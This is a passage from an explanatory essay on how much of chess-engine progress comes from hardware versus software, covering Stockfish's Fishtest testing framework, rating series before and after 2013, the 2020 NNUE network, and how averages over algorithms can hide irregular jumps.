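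*Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) finds the same split using a test by Bob Hyatt, the developer of the engine Crafty. On identical hardware, the 2010 version of Crafty was 377 points stronger than the 1995 version. But Crafty was no longer the best engine by 2010. Rybka 4 was more than 300 points stronger, so the software gain among the best engines was nearly twice as large.

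*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers a longer period, from 1957 to 2019. Leading programs gained 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected 200 points from every tenfold increase in speed. By that rule, compute accounts for about 28 of the 37.6 points. The paper reports that compute explains 88% of the variation in performance, but some of that is probably due to software, which improved over the same decades.

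Software made a larger contribution in the Stockfish comparison. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, which is five doublings in eight years. Affordable processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, which closed 189 points of the gap. Hardware therefore explains half of the 379-point difference or 30% of the 631-point difference, and software explains the rest. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

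### Engines that suit larger computers

Some of a new engine's advantage may come from being designed for new computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches to find out:

1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its time, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

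The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. The second also measures the benefit of being suited to larger computers, which is similar to the scale-dependent gains in neural networks.

Stockfish 8, from 2016, can match the level of play of Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with about a fiftieth of the compute. At that level, software efficiency doubled roughly every four years, and the total gain was far smaller than the gain from hardware, which was well over 1,000-fold. At Stockfish 8's level, the software gain looks enormous, because adding compute to Fritz can't realistically bring it that far. Switching levels partway through a series would therefore create a false break, as with the accuracy targets on ImageNet.

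The value of extra compute also changes with scale. According to one reply to Christiano, doubling compute adds about 300 points at very small amounts of compute, 70 in the range where engines usually run, and 30 after roughly ten doublings. A 70-point improvement could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from about a quarter of a doubling to more than two doublings.

### How Fishtest tests a change

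Most changes to a strong engine add a few rating points at best, so developers need thousands of games to detect them. Gary Linscott wrote Fishtest to divide those games among many computers, so that developers could get each result sooner and test more ideas. In *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, mcostalba announced it as the big news of the Stockfish 3 release.

According to the Fishtest documentation, when a developer submits a change to Stockfish, each volunteer's computer downloads and compiles the current and modified versions, plays a batch of games between them in the background, and uploads the results.

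A fixed number of games would waste time on changes that are obviously good or bad, so most tests are sequential. The server compares two hypotheses about the change, such as a small loss of strength and a small gain. It keeps a running total of the evidence, the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln(probability of the results under the gain / probability of the results under the loss)

The change passes when the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails when it falls to −2.94. The threshold is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the risk of a wrong decision at about 5% under either hypothesis.

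NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) includes one such test, meant to check that a complicated change did not weaken the engine. The modified version won 21,615 games, lost 21,452 and drew 40,133. Its score of 50.1% corresponds to a gain of about 0.7 Elo points. At roughly 30 seconds a game, these 83,200 games would take 29 days on one processor core or 42 minutes on 1,000 cores.

Fishtest had 1,130 testers and 162 developers by June 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It can run tests on tens of thousands of cores, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16. Even the release of Fishtest therefore brought more compute and more contributors along with a better tool.

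### Progress before and after 2013

In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Hair rated 57 versions of Stockfish on one type of processor. Each version played 100 games against every other. The table uses his ratings of the development versions from each December, with Stockfish 8 set to zero. The margin of error for each rating is 6 to 8 points.

| Development version | Rating | Gain since the previous row |
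|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2012 | −494 | |
| 19 December 2013 | −288 | 206 |
| 22 December 2014 | −184 | 104 |
| 22 December 2015 | −88 | 96 |
| 22 December 2016 | 8 | 96 |

Stockfish improved about twice as fast in Fishtest's first year as in the next three. Part of the difference comes from a weak starting point. The December 2012 version was 32 points below Stockfish 2.3.1, released that September, so the developers had apparently made the engine worse without noticing, a mistake Fishtest is designed to catch. From Stockfish 2.3.1 to December 2013, the engine gained 174 points in 15 months, or about 140 a year.

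The burst looks like a level shift spread over a year, as developers tried ideas that they previously couldn't test well. It is harder to say whether the later pace of about 100 points a year was also faster than the pace before Fishtest, because only two or three of Hair's versions predate it. Rerunning the Stockfish releases from 2008 to 2012 on the same hardware would show the earlier pace.

Other engines give a rough idea of the earlier pace. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarises Grace's study, puts chess progress at about 50 points a year over four decades, with perhaps half of it from hardware, which leaves about 25 points a year for software. Hair's ratings come only from games between Stockfish versions, and such games exaggerate rating differences. If they exaggerate his figures as much as they do the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13, his 100 points a year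 would be about 60 on an independent list, still more than twice the earlier software rate.

But progress at the frontier had sped up before Fishtest. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a jump worth about four years of progress in 2008, the year Rybka 3 came out. One independent list rated Rybka 3 101 points above the previous version on the same number of processors. Rybka was a closed commercial engine, so this gain came without a public testing network.

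Participants in Hair's discussion thought that Rybka had once improved as fast as Stockfish, and that the rival engines Komodo and Houdini had almost kept up with Stockfish. This suggests that some of the improvement after 2013 had causes common to all engines. Better software for running test matches became available to everyone in those years. However, as with MiniSat, rivals could study Stockfish's open code, so comparing them with Stockfish would understate any benefit to the whole field.

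### Whether more tests mean faster progress

*Estimating Idea Production* takes a different approach and asks whether Stockfish improved faster when Fishtest completed more tests. Leaving out random variation, its model is

growth rate of efficiency = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is Stockfish's efficiency, I is the number of tests completed each day, and θ is a constant. The estimates are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Doubling the number of daily tests therefore raises the pace of improvement by about 31%. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the pace by 28%, because further improvements are harder to find.

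In this model, if testing doubles permanently, progress speeds up only for a while. Growth then returns to its old rate, with efficiency about 1.8 times as high as it would have been. A better testing system would produce a gradual level shift, which fits the burst in 2013.

The effect of testing is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the direction of causation is uncertain. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and the analysis doesn't correct for this. The number of tests grew by 23% a year, which can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year according to the model. The observed efficiency growth of 55% a year should therefore slow unless testing grows faster.

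### The neural network of 2020

In August 2020 Stockfish added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) to evaluate positions, which earlier versions did with hand-written rules. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

A single algorithmic improvement of this kind should cause a level shift, and the jump is easy to see. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that, in tests of 40,000 games, Stockfish's strength rose sharply after the change. *Estimating Idea Production* also shows a discontinuity in 2020. Such jumps are rare even in simulations from the paper's fitted model, which allows for sudden gains.

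Ratings have risen more slowly since then. The Stockfish blog reports a gain of up to 50 points from version 15 to version 16, which came out 14 months apart. Version 18, released in early 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, released in September 2024. These figures imply gains of roughly 30 to 45 points a year, compared with about 100 a year in Hair's series for 2014 to 2016. The network therefore raised ratings but did not make them rise faster over the long term.

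Efficiency gains may not have slowed as much as rating gains. A gain of 40 points is equivalent to 0.6 doublings of compute if each doubling adds 70 points, but 1.3 doublings if each adds only 30. Strong engines also draw most games from balanced positions, so Stockfish's testers now use openings that favour one side, which makes differences in strength easier to detect. The rating formula matters too. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), one contributor argues that progress appears to falter when engines are rated with the program BayesElo but looks healthy with another, Ordo.

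Same-hardware tests also leave out the compute used to train the network. Stockfish's networks learn partly from data produced by Leela, another neural-network engine. The jump in 2020 therefore reflects both a better algorithm and a large amount of computation done before the game.

### Smooth averages and irregular steps

Chess may give a misleading impression of how algorithms usually improve. According to another reply to Christiano, people choose chess for such studies because its progress has been unusually long and consistent. Problems that one breakthrough solved, or that nobody made progress on for decades, are less appealing to study.

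Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's 2021 survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, covers a much broader range of algorithms. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace families of algorithms, each made up of the known methods for one problem. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, about half of the families improved little or not at all. The others typically improved as fast as hardware or faster, at least on problems of moderate size.

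Progress within an algorithm family can come in large steps. Suppose the best algorithm for a problem with n items needs n² operations, and a new one needs n·log₂ n. With a million items, the number of operations falls by a factor of about 50,000, or almost 16 doublings at once. The family may then not improve again for decades.

An average over many such families can still look smooth. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, half never improve, and each of the others improves once, by ten doublings, in a random year over half a century. About ten problems improve each year, so average efficiency grows by roughly 0.1 doublings a year, although no individual problem follows that trend. If a new tool made one more problem 1,000 times easier, the average would rise by only 0.01 doublings. Normal year-to-year variation, about three times as large, would hide that rise.

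A chess rating also averages performance over many openings and types of position, so a tool could greatly improve an engine's endgames and barely change its rating. An analyst could look for such effects in individual problems or positions, but would then have to adjust for testing many series.
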